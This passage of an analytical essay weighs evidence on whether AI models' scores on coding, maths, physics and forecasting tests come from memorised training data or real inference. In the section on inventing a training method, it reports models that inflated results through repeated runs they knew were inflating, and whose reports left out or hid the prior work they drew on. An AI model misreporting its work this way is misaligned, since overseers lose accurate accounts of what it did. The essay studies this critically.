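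There are at least three explanations for o3's 76%. It may have recalled the bugs and their fixes. It may have known the project's layout, such as that Django keeps its username checks in validators.py, without remembering any particular bug there. Or it may have worked from the names and error messages in the report. Using the layout counts as inference in the sense used here, because the model still has to work out the answer from it. But like a stored profile of a writer, knowledge of a layout doesn't help with a project that wasn't in the model's training data.

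Different comparisons separate these explanations, provided that the reports are equally clear.

| Comparison | Recall of the bug | Knowledge of the layout | Clues in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark bugs and other old bugs, same projects | Better on the benchmark if more copies of it are online | No difference | No difference |
| Old bugs and bugs after the training cutoff, same projects | Worse on new bugs | Little difference | No difference |
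| New bugs in famous and in unfamiliar projects | Fails on both | Worse on unfamiliar projects | Little difference |
| With and without a list of the project's files | Little gain from the list | Little gain from the list | Large gain from the list |

### Old bugs, new bugs and other projects

Liang and colleagues ran several of these comparisons and also recalculated the scores without the reports that contained a path or an import statement. These are the results for o3.

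| Tasks | All reports | Reports without a path |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 71% |
| Other bugs from the original SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Newer bugs in three of the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Bugs in two outside projects, pandas and PyTorch | 55% | 47% |
| RefactorBench (requests to reorganise code) | 43% | 42% |
| Projects in the language C# | 30% | 18% |

The paper's abstract contrasts the 76% with "up to 53%" on outside projects. The detailed results differ slightly, ranging from 46% to 56% across the ten models, but they are still well below 76%.

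Liang and colleagues interpret the fall from 76% to 69% as a sign that models had memorised the benchmark's own tasks. This is weak evidence, because software engineers had chosen the 500 tasks partly for their clear descriptions, and a clear report should make the file easier to guess. The comparison group also had only 200 bugs, so a seven-point gap is of borderline statistical significance.

The fall from 69% to 59% is more informative, because no one had selected either group for clarity in the same way. It suggests that the model remembered something about the older bugs. It may understate the effect of memory, because the "newer" bugs date from after SWE-bench was created in 2023, and some of them could still have been in the training data of models released in 2025.

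The researchers also argue that the models are overfitted to the benchmark's dozen projects, but their own numbers hardly support this. Special familiarity with those projects should have helped o3 with their newer bugs too, yet it scored only four points higher on these than on bugs in pandas and PyTorch. However, the pandas and PyTorch bugs were the earliest ones available, so o3 may have recalled some of them. Both projects are also among the most widely used Python libraries, and a model could know their layout as well as Django's. The lower rows of the table add little, because RefactorBench's instructions average about 15 tokens and the C# set is small.

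### What a list of files adds

In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) asked two older Claude models which files a bug fix would probably change. The models saw the bug report, either alone or with a list of the project's files, but never the code itself. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one correct file.

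| Bugs | Report only | Report and file list |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 84% |
| Five other popular projects | 43% | 69% |
| Various projects, January 2025 | 35% | 87% |
| Various projects, September 2025 | 34% | 74% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, so it could not have memorized the bugs from 2025, yet it found the faulty file for about a third of them from the report alone. Evidently the task is often possible with so little context, though Prathifkumar and colleagues say it should be logically impossible. The benchmark score should therefore be compared with about 35%, not zero.

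Giving the model a list of files raised its score on the January bugs by 52 points but its score on the benchmark by only 11. For the benchmark, the model apparently already had most of the information in the list. Clearer reports alone would not explain this, because the benchmark would then have kept its lead when both sets came with a list. But we can't tell from this result whether the model had learned the layout of the projects or had memorized the individual bugs, since either would make the list nearly redundant.

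Prathifkumar and colleagues put more weight on a stricter count, which required the model to name every file the fix changed. On this count, Claude 3.5 scored 65% on the benchmark from the report alone and between 12% and 17% on the other sets. This gap exaggerates the role of memory. Liang and colleagues' percentages imply that about 430 of the 500 benchmark fixes changed a single file. Many of the January fixes must have changed several, because with the list Claude found at least one file for 87% of them but all the files for only 43%.

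### Fixes quoted from memory

Asking a model for details that the layout doesn't contain, such as the wording of the fix, can separate recall of a bug from knowledge of the layout. OpenAI did this before it stopped reporting scores on its own benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, trying different approaches across 15 turns.

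For some tasks, all three models reproduced parts of the historical fix or the bug report. Given only a Django task's identification number, Gemini produced the changed lines and their line numbers. It must have recalled them, because nobody could infer a line number from an identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

GPT-5 could see the answers while asking its questions and might have revealed some of them. OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could reproduce, so the experiment shows that some of the benchmark was in the training data, but not how much of the score depended on it.

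In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models recall details of a bug and its fix. Human experts revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece and judged whether its replies contained details it had not yet been given. For every model tested, they found such details in more than 65% of tasks. This figure probably overstates recall, because it includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which a model can sometimes infer. In more than 18% of tasks, the model produced actual changes from the fix or details of the tests. That is a better estimate, although a model might guess a very short fix.

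Researchers can occasionally search the training data itself. According to Prathifkumar and colleagues, a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the training data of StarCoder, an open programming model. StarCoder is old, and developers of the leading models don't allow this kind of search.

### Tests that reject correct answers

OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because its grading was faulty. It audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one task's tests import a function called get_annotation, which the bug report never mentions, so a fix that gives the function another name fails. In another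 18.8%, the tests checked for things not mentioned in the report. One SymPy report describes a single bug, but the original change fixed three, and the tests cover all three.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, still well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025.

Unfair tests should lower scores and contamination should raise them, but unfair tests also happen to help detect recall, because passing them requires information the solver isn't given. A model that infers its fix from the report and the code should usually fail them, while one that remembers the historical fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new option called edit_only, which the report did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that an option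 of that name might have been added around Django 4.1, which is correct.

The latest scores support the same conclusion. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a public ranking, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% in September 2026, which leaves 15 failures. Even if all 15 were among the 82 faulty tasks, the model passed at least 67 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers thought extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. Memory of the historical fixes is a likely explanation for many of these passes, although a strong model may sometimes guess what a programmer would call a function, and the benchmark's maintainers may have repaired some of the tests.

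The tests also accept some incorrect fixes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stricter tests and ran them on 11,041 fixes that had passed the original ones. About 20% failed, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed AI-written fixes and would have turned down many that had passed the tests.

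A model working with the full code could look up the answer, because a project's stored history can include the later fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", says that Epoch deletes any history after each report's date and blocks internet access. Otherwise, a model might score highly without using memory or inference.

### Disguising a famous project

To measure how much of an ordinary score depends on familiarity when the model can read the code, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects, much as Kambhampati's group had disguised its block-stacking problems. They reworded the bug reports, changed the order of the code, rewrote the passages near the bug, and renamed the projects' files and functions. Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, for example. The software behaved the same way and still had the bug.

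With all the changes combined, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Rewording the report made little or no difference by itself. Renaming lowered scores the most, by between 6.0 and 7.4 points for the three models tested on it.

On disguised projects, more than 80% of these two models' extra steps went into exploring the code. In one Django task, the model needed 217 steps instead of 37 to submit the same fix. This fits the experiments on naming files, since a model can go almost straight to the right place in a familiar project but has to search an unfamiliar one.

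However, misleading names would slow down any programmer, even one who had never seen Django. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise alone does not make tasks harder. This evidence is limited because 17.27% is only 19 tasks. If the score had fallen by the same proportion as on the benchmark, the model would have solved four or five fewer tasks, and chance could mask a difference that small.

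Even if lost familiarity caused the whole fall, GPT-5.4-mini kept about three-quarters of its score and DeepSeek-v4-Flash kept more than 90%. By comparison, GPT-4's score on the disguised block-stacking problems had fallen almost to zero. A model may still recognise a well-known bug under other names, so the disguise may not rule out memory entirely. But these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models were mostly reciting old fixes.

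### Fresh and private code

Defenders of the models can also point to scores that have kept rising on newer tests. After dropping its own benchmark, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder one from Scale AI. OpenAI found some contamination there too, but it was much rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

SWE-bench Pro includes tasks from private commercial code, which are the most useful for separating memory from inference because a model can't have memorized the bug or the code's layout if the code was never public. According to Morph, a vendor of coding tools, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led Scale's rankings in September 2026 with 51.5% on the private tasks and 61.5% on the public ones. The previous best on the private tasks was 47.1%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Developers report higher scores, up to 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, but they run the benchmark themselves with different software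 around the model.

A model that repairs half of the bugs in code it has never seen must be inferring most of the fixes. The ten-point gap between private and public tasks may partly reflect familiarity with the public projects, but the commercial projects could also be harder. A difference in difficulty could also help explain the much larger gap between these scores and the 97% on SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain report that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in under an hour, so a model could do worse on newer tests without having memorised anything.

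Cognition's FrontierCode changes both the tasks and the grading. For the first version, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. The grading assesses whether a maintainer would accept the code change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, hidden tests check the code's behaviour, while a maintainer's list of criteria also covers its style and the project's conventions.

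FrontierCode measures useful programming better than SWE-bench Verified does, because it doesn't reward a fix merely for passing a few historical tests. It is less useful for determining whether a model remembers or infers, because the projects are open source, so a model may know their layout, and the stricter standard lowers the score whether or not memory helped. To isolate the effect of memory, someone would have to use the same standard to grade fixes for old and new bugs of similar difficulty from the same projects.

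## Mathematics: remembered questions and new results

An easy way to check whether a model has memorized a mathematics test question is to show it the beginning and see whether it can write the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with Qwen2.5, a family of open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba and known for their strength in mathematics.

One problem in the public test MATH-500 begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly as published, with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, made up a different question about divisors.

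The table shows how often two of the models reproduced the missing text word for word. AMC and AIME are American school competitions.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given first 80% | Given first 60% | Llama 3.1 8B, given first 80% | Given first 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 17.8% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 55.4% | 42.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
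| MinervaMath | 2.9% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

Some endings are easy to guess when most of the question is visible. Both models completed 5 of the 100 LiveMathBench problems from the first 80% of the text, although these problems were released after the models. With only 60% of the text, the models almost never completed problems from the newer tests, so Qwen's 54.6% completion rate on MATH-500 is very hard to explain without recall.

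The two AIME rows are the best evidence against the possibility that the newer problems simply have less predictable wording, since they come from the same competition a year apart. Given 80% of each question, Qwen completed 17 of the 30 from 2024 and 5 of the 30 from 2025, while Llama completed 4 and 3. Making a problem public does not guarantee that a model can complete it. MinervaMath dates from 2022, before either model, and Qwen could complete hardly any of it.

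Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when it saw only the first 60% of each problem, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench the figures were 2% and 1%. Qwen may have solved the MATH-500 problems rather than recalled their answers, because once it has written out the missing text, it can work on the complete problem. In the example, n has to divide 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. Wu and colleagues point out that Qwen's output often contained coherent working and even computer code, which suggests to them that the training data included worked solutions. But a model that was solving the problem would write such working too. The experiment therefore shows that Qwen had stored many of the questions, but not how often it had stored the answers.

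### Rewards from a coin flip

The training stage that produces reasoning models normally rewards only attempts that end in a correct answer. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5 improved on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or wrong, while Llama improved little or not at all.

Wu and colleagues reproduced this on MATH-500 by rewarding each attempt at random, with a probability of one half, whatever its answer. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose noticeably. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them.

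Much of the gain came from how the researchers measured the starting point. They put the questions in a chat format that this version of the model had not been trained on, and it scored much higher without the format. Most of the apparent improvement only brought the model up to that higher score.

Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to the training algorithm's limit on how far an update should move a token's probability. In their example, the limit is 20% of the old value in either direction. If random rewards push the probability past a limit, the algorithm tends to push it back. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the corrections in the two directions roughly cancel. For a token at 0.85, the lower limit is 0.68, but the upper one would be 1.02, which is above the maximum probability of 1. Only the upward correction can occur, so the token becomes even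 more likely.

Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already confident about. If the model has memorized a problem, its most confident continuation is usually the correct one, so its accuracy rises even though it has learned nothing new.

To test this, Wu and colleagues used a program to generate problems that no model could have memorized. Each problem is a chain of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions on numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained the models on 700 problems of either five or ten steps, and set aside 300 of each length for evaluation. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and ended up scoring higher than the best of 16 attempts it made before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. When they reversed the rewards, so that worse answers earned more,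 performance collapsed.

This supports contamination as the explanation but doesn't settle it, because the sums are not only newer than MATH-500 but also long calculations with many decimal places. The researchers had to give partial credit for close answers, since Qwen would almost never have earned an all-or-nothing reward. The mechanism they describe also doesn't require memory, because random rewards would strengthen a model's confidence even when it comes from being good at that kind of step. A closer control would use new competition problems that Qwen answers as confidently as the old ones.

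Even with correct rewards, Llama never beat the best of its own 16 attempts on the sums, whereas Qwen did. So Qwen seems to have been better at arithmetic as well as having memorized test questions. Evidence that a model has memorized a test therefore doesn't show that it can do nothing else.

### Changing the question

An older check alters the question instead of cutting it short. In 2024 Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of new school math problems in the style of the public test GSM8K. Some models scored clearly worse on the new set, while the leading ones dropped only a little. The same year, researchers at Apple made GSM-Symbolic by turning GSM8K questions into templates and filling in new names and numbers. Scores tended to fall when the numbers changed, and fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark to the questions.

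Scores can fall like this for reasons other than the loss of remembered answers. New numbers may make the arithmetic harder, and an irrelevant remark may mislead someone who has never seen the original question. GSM1k isolates the effect of memory better than the other test because its makers tried to match the difficulty of the old problems. School problems are now too easy to distinguish the leading models, but physicists have since applied much the same idea to research.

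*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Contributors often started from a calculation in one of their own recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. For example, one paper calculated a property of black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, and the problem is to find the corresponding result in four dimensions. A solver has to adapt the equations and, because these have no exact solution, write a program. This took one of the paper's authors about a day.

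Chandra and colleagues ran five agents once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web search, of 50 | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The answers were numbers that an agent could not plausibly guess by luck. On the black-hole problem, two of the weaker agents, Gemini and GLM, used formulas from the original paper that hold only in five dimensions, a mistake that altered problems are good at exposing. Both had web search, so they may have copied the formulas from the paper rather than recalled them. On another problem, Opus took its starting data from a paper although the question specified different data, and it avoided this error when it could not search. Copying an old solution can evidently lead to the same mistake whether a model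 remembers the solution or has just looked it up.

Removing web search made little difference overall, even though many of the problems depend on formulas from the literature that the questions don't include. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of that literature. This is a particularly clear case of a model inferring an answer from remembered premises. Astra had learned the formulas, but no publication contained the number it had to calculate from them.

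Chandra and colleagues can't completely rule out leaks, because some contributors had used AI tools while solving their own problems, and a company might in principle have trained on those conversations. But in several cases Astra's answer looked wrong until the experts found an error in their own solution and saw that Astra was right. A model that had stored the expert's solution would have repeated the error.

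### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems are a stronger test than unpublished problems of the claim that models only recall, because an unpublished problem already has a solution in somebody's notes, while an open problem should have none.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing problems out of about 4,000 that the company had given it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). For 127 of them, OpenAI also published code that lets a computer check the proof. thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model mostly worked from a single prompt and used an average of three hours' computing per solution.

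On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. A day later, the organisations that maintain Lean and its library of proofs confirmed that it was correct, as *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* (Singal, 2026) describes.

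These were some of many such results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. According to thezvi, OpenAI's October release alone included 90 of the top 500 open problems in one ranking.

A problem is called open when the people who keep track of it know of no solution, so an answer can sit unnoticed in an old paper, and a model trained on that paper could recall it. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand conjectures, and Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) describes how one researcher first used ChatGPT to search the literature for existing solutions to similar problems. It also reports that ChatGPT constructed an original proof in at least two cases. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*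 reports that some of the work in OpenAI's October release duplicated earlier work by other people.

Unpublished work is another possible source. After OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, an academic suggested that it might have drawn on his private work. OpenAI denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. *Slopocalypse*, a hostile post on a Columbia University mathematics site, raises the same suspicion about the October results. The organisers of First Proof, a test for AI systems, guarded against a related problem. Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) describes how 11 mathematicians chose ten questions they had solved but not published, and encrypted the solutions until after the deadline.

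A leak could explain a single result, but it is a poor explanation for so many, because dozens of mathematicians would have had to solve famous problems, keep quiet about it, and still put their solutions where an AI company could collect them. It is more plausible that models picked up useful partial ideas from unpublished drafts, but they would still have had to find the proofs from those premises.

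thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces Alpöge's account of the proof, which gives some idea of how much it drew on older work. He describes the argument as a descendant of one by Stepanov, which settles a simpler version of the hypothesis for objects called function fields. Stepanov's argument is difficult to adapt because it relies on something that is hard to find among whole numbers. Alpöge was working on combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem. From there, by his account, Claude far outpaced him and proposed a crucial step that he expects to astonish other mathematicians. We therefore can't credit Claude with the entire proof, but neither Claude nor Alpöge could have remembered it.

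### Complete questions and faint clues

These results refute the view that a language model can only return answers stored in training. They are much weaker evidence that a model can read faint clues. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis contains everything that determines whether it is true, and the solver has to find a chain of steps that each follow with certainty. By contrast, a photograph of sand and sky could show many different beaches. Naming the right one requires judging how strongly each cue favours one place over another, and deduction cannot supply a cue that the picture lacks.

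Mathematicians can also check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. OpenAI released solutions to about 9% of the problems it had posed and no data on the others. This would be a serious gap if the answers were names or places, because a model that guesses often enough will sometimes be right. Nobody arrives at a long, correct proof by luck, so the missing data matter for judging how reliable the model is, but not whether it recalled the answers. The photographer is in a much worse position, because if a model names ten beaches and gets nine wrong, the photographer may not be able to tell from the answers alone which one is right.

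Agents have done less well when their work can't be checked automatically. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports an experiment that gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days to work and open web access. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments, but they struggled to decide which ideas deserved more effort and when to abandon one. The papers' original authors rejected both resulting manuscripts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Two manuscripts are a very small sample, but a lack of technical knowledge alone would have made the agents fail earlier.

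One problem in the physics collection does resemble reading clues. It gives a curve and asks for the equation that produced it, so the solver has to work backwards from an effect to its cause. Chandra and colleagues included it because researchers often have to find the physics behind slightly imprecise data. It was the only problem that Astra missed with web search, and no other agent solved it either. This is suggestive, but one question is weak evidence, especially as the intended solution involves some play on the terms of the prompt.

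Goedecke's photographs are better evidence that the two abilities don't always improve together, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did worse on them than the older o3.

### A method the models had not seen

Unlike a mathematical proof, a new technique for training language models can only be judged by experiment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a strong existing training procedure and asked them to invent a technique that would beat it. For comparison, Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access.

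GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain that SDPO brings, or 35% if we ignore that its technique made training considerably slower. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's small gain seems to have come from existing methods it could draw on, so the experiment produced no clear example of a useful new idea.

The models' reports concealed some of this. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and they wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the results. Their reports described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them, so a reader who relied on the reports would have overestimated how much the models had invented.

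While Owen and Bye were finishing their report, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by building on a partial version of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account, although it had searched its starting code for the abbreviation. Owen and Bye think memory explains most of its score.

They may be right, but comparing Astra with the older models can't show it. Unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra had probably read about the method, but it is also a more capable model in general, so it might have done better even if the paper had never appeared. The difference in scores combines the two effects and doesn't show how large each one is.

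| | Method not known | Method known |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | GPT-5.6 Sol: 15% of the gain; Fable 5: no improvement | Fable 5 with the paper supplied: still short of SDPO |
| Newer models | No result, because training probably included the paper | GPT-6 Astra: highest score, still short of SDPO |

Within a row, the model generation stays the same and only the knowledge changes. This comparison is possible for the older models because Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. Fable 5 still did not match the original result. Fable 5.1, a newer model that probably remembered the paper, started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Knowing the idea was evidently not enough, and the models also had trouble carrying it out.

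The empty cell is harder to fill. Nobody can remove Astra's memory of the paper, so Epoch AI would have to choose another method, published after Astra's training data ended, and give it to the older models too. If Astra still did better, memory of the method could not be the reason.

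## Forecasting past events and future ones

Researchers who test forecasting face the same problem Epoch AI had with GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the method it was meant to invent. They can ask a model about the future and wait months or years for the outcome. More often they run a backtest, in which they give the model only information from before a past date and ask what happened next. They can score the answers at once, but if the events came before the training cutoff, the model may remember them.

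*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a statement the US Federal Reserve issued in 2021. A model could infer from the wording that inflation was about to rise. If its training data included commentary from 2021 and 2022, it could also remember that inflation rose. Limiting the prompt to material from before the outcome doesn't solve this, because the outcome may be stored in the model, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out.

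### Figures remembered to the decimal

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured how much of this material was stored in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked the model for the value of an economic or financial figure on a given date. They also showed it each day's front-page headlines from The Wall Street Journal and asked for the date.

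| Task | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate: average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Daily close of the S&P 500 share index: average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Same: right direction of change | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| Daily close, given the two previous closes: average error | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| Same: right direction of change | 80.8% | 54.4% |
| Headlines: right year | 98.5% | 28.8% |
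| Headlines: exact date | 47.0% | 7.9% |

Nobody could get so close to 405 months of unemployment figures from general knowledge of the American economy, so GPT-4o must have stored the numbers. Its recall was most accurate for prominent things. For share prices in the decade before the cutoff, its average error was about 3% for the largest companies and 15% for the smallest.

When GPT-4o saw the two previous closes, its average error was nearly the same before and after the cutoff. The similar errors do not show that it forecast equally well in both periods or that memory played no part, because a share index usually moves by less than 1% in a day and a model can achieve a small error by repeating yesterday's close. Repeating that close does not predict the direction of the next move, and GPT-4o's accuracy on direction fell from 81% before the cutoff to 54% after it, close to chance.

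### Telling the model to forget

Telling the model to ignore everything after the chosen date can fail. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked for American economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. When they put this instruction only in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model ignored it. Its answers for the years after 2010 were off by an average of 0.05 percentage points, and it declined only one of 51 questions.

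Repeating the instruction in the user's message had more effect. GPT-4o then declined 38 of the 51 questions, and its 13 answers were off by 0.59 points. This result is more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests, but results from the first version of the prompt show that the model still had the figures. It may have been acting as a less informed forecaster would.

A model's denial that it knows something is also unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues asked the same version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its knowledge ran to November 2023, it gave the correct date and city. (Newspapers had discussed a possible meeting in October, so it may have guessed.)

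In another test, Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for each day's S&P 500 close and told it to use nothing it knew from after the previous day. The instruction raised its average error only from 0.61% to 0.81%. This alone is weak evidence that the model ignored the instruction, since repeating the previous day's close from memory would do about as well. However, GPT-4o got the direction right 70% of the time, which is hard to explain without memory of the day itself. With a false cutoff at the end of 2015, its average error for the following years was 0.03%, which no forecaster could achieve.

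Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove formally that such outputs cannot show what the model would have predicted without knowledge of the outcome, because a correct answer may come from skill or recall, and a wrong one from a lack of skill or from a model giving an answer other than the one it memorized. The proof holds if we assume nothing else about the model. In practice we can assume, for example, that nobody forecasts a share index to within 0.03%, so a backtest can sometimes prove recall, but a believable score, such as 60% of directions right, cannot rule it out.

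### Hiding the company's name

To test whether a model can predict share prices from company news, some researchers hide the company's identity in old documents before showing them to the model. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could still identify the company in earnings calls, in which executives discuss recent results with investors. They took the chief executive's opening statement, replaced names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders, and asked the model which company was speaking. It was right for every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which it could not have achieved by always guessing the same famous company. Across broader groups of companies, it was right for 66% of calls by large companies and 31% of calls by small ones.

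One masked statement came from Ethan Allen, an American furniture company, and GPT-4o gave the company, quarter and year. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe the language as generic, but the speaker mentions design centers, separate wholesale and retail backlogs, and a recent change in the tax laws. Design centers suggest furniture, and the United States cut its corporate tax rate at the end of 2017. GPT-4o could have inferred the answer from these cues. It could also have recalled the answer, since transcripts of earnings calls are widely available and a masked transcript is nearly the same as the original.

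GPT-4o gave the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls, but for only 2% of Meta's and 1% of Microsoft's. This gap is more likely to come from a mismatch in labels than from differences in how much of each call the model had stored. Apple's numbering of its quarters matches the calendar quarter in which it holds the call, whereas Meta's and Microsoft's numbering does not. If the researchers labelled the calls by calendar date, a model that gave Meta's or Microsoft's own quarter would be wrong almost every time. GPT-4o got the year right for 73% of Meta's calls, so picking the quarter at random would have scored about 18%, well above the actual 2%.

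Headlines from after the cutoff provide a better test. When the model saw at least ten masked headlines about one company from the same month, it named the company for 21% of the groups from before the cutoff and 29% of the groups from after it. The later sample has only 133 groups, and its mix of companies may differ. Still, the model could evidently identify companies from text it had never seen, much as other models named the writers of unpublished reviews.

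GPT-4o had much less to work with when given a single headline. For the largest tenth of companies, it named the right company 7.5% of the time before the cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues note that this is over five times the rate of random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%, so the result is little evidence that the model used the cues.

Once a model has identified a company, it may also recall what happened to that company. Suppose a statement from early 2007, with the company's name masked, describes a computer maker's plans for its first phone. A model could infer that the company is Apple and then recall how well the iPhone sold. If it predicts that the shares will rise, its answer combines an inference about the company with recall of the outcome, and the backtest counts both as foresight. Masking the name prevents neither step, and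 it gives less protection against models that are better at working from sparse cues.

Even a model that can't name the company may recognise the industry, or the mood of late 2008, and remember what happened next. Removing more detail would make this harder, but it would also remove information a forecaster needs. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a smartphone maker reporting weak demand in China at the end of 2018. Those details make it plain that the company is Apple, but the news is nearly useless for a forecast without them.

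It is less clear how much this recall improves actual forecasts. In one experiment, GPT-4o first reduced each headline to a sentence about its likely effect on the company. "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" became a remark about extra revenue from a new market. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked that sentence too, then asked GPT-4o whether the share price would rise or fall that day. For seven large technology companies, GPT-4o was right 51% to 58% of the time on days before the cutoff when it gave an answer. If it remembered the price movements, these forecasts should have been better than later ones, but for five of the seven companies it did better after the cutoff. The later samples contain at most 36 days per company, too few to rule out a modest effect of memory.

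Lopez-Lira and colleagues also cite a study in which forecasts from anonymised headlines beat forecasts from the originals, even within the training period. Its explanation was that general knowledge about a company distracted the model more than memory of the outcome helped it. So the experiments show that a model can identify masked companies and has stored many later prices, but they don't measure how often it identifies a masked company and then recalls its later price.

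### Questions and search results from the future

Even a model with no memory of the outcome can infer it from how researchers build a backtest. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who already knows the answer and asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because the traveller could not know it was no until 2040.

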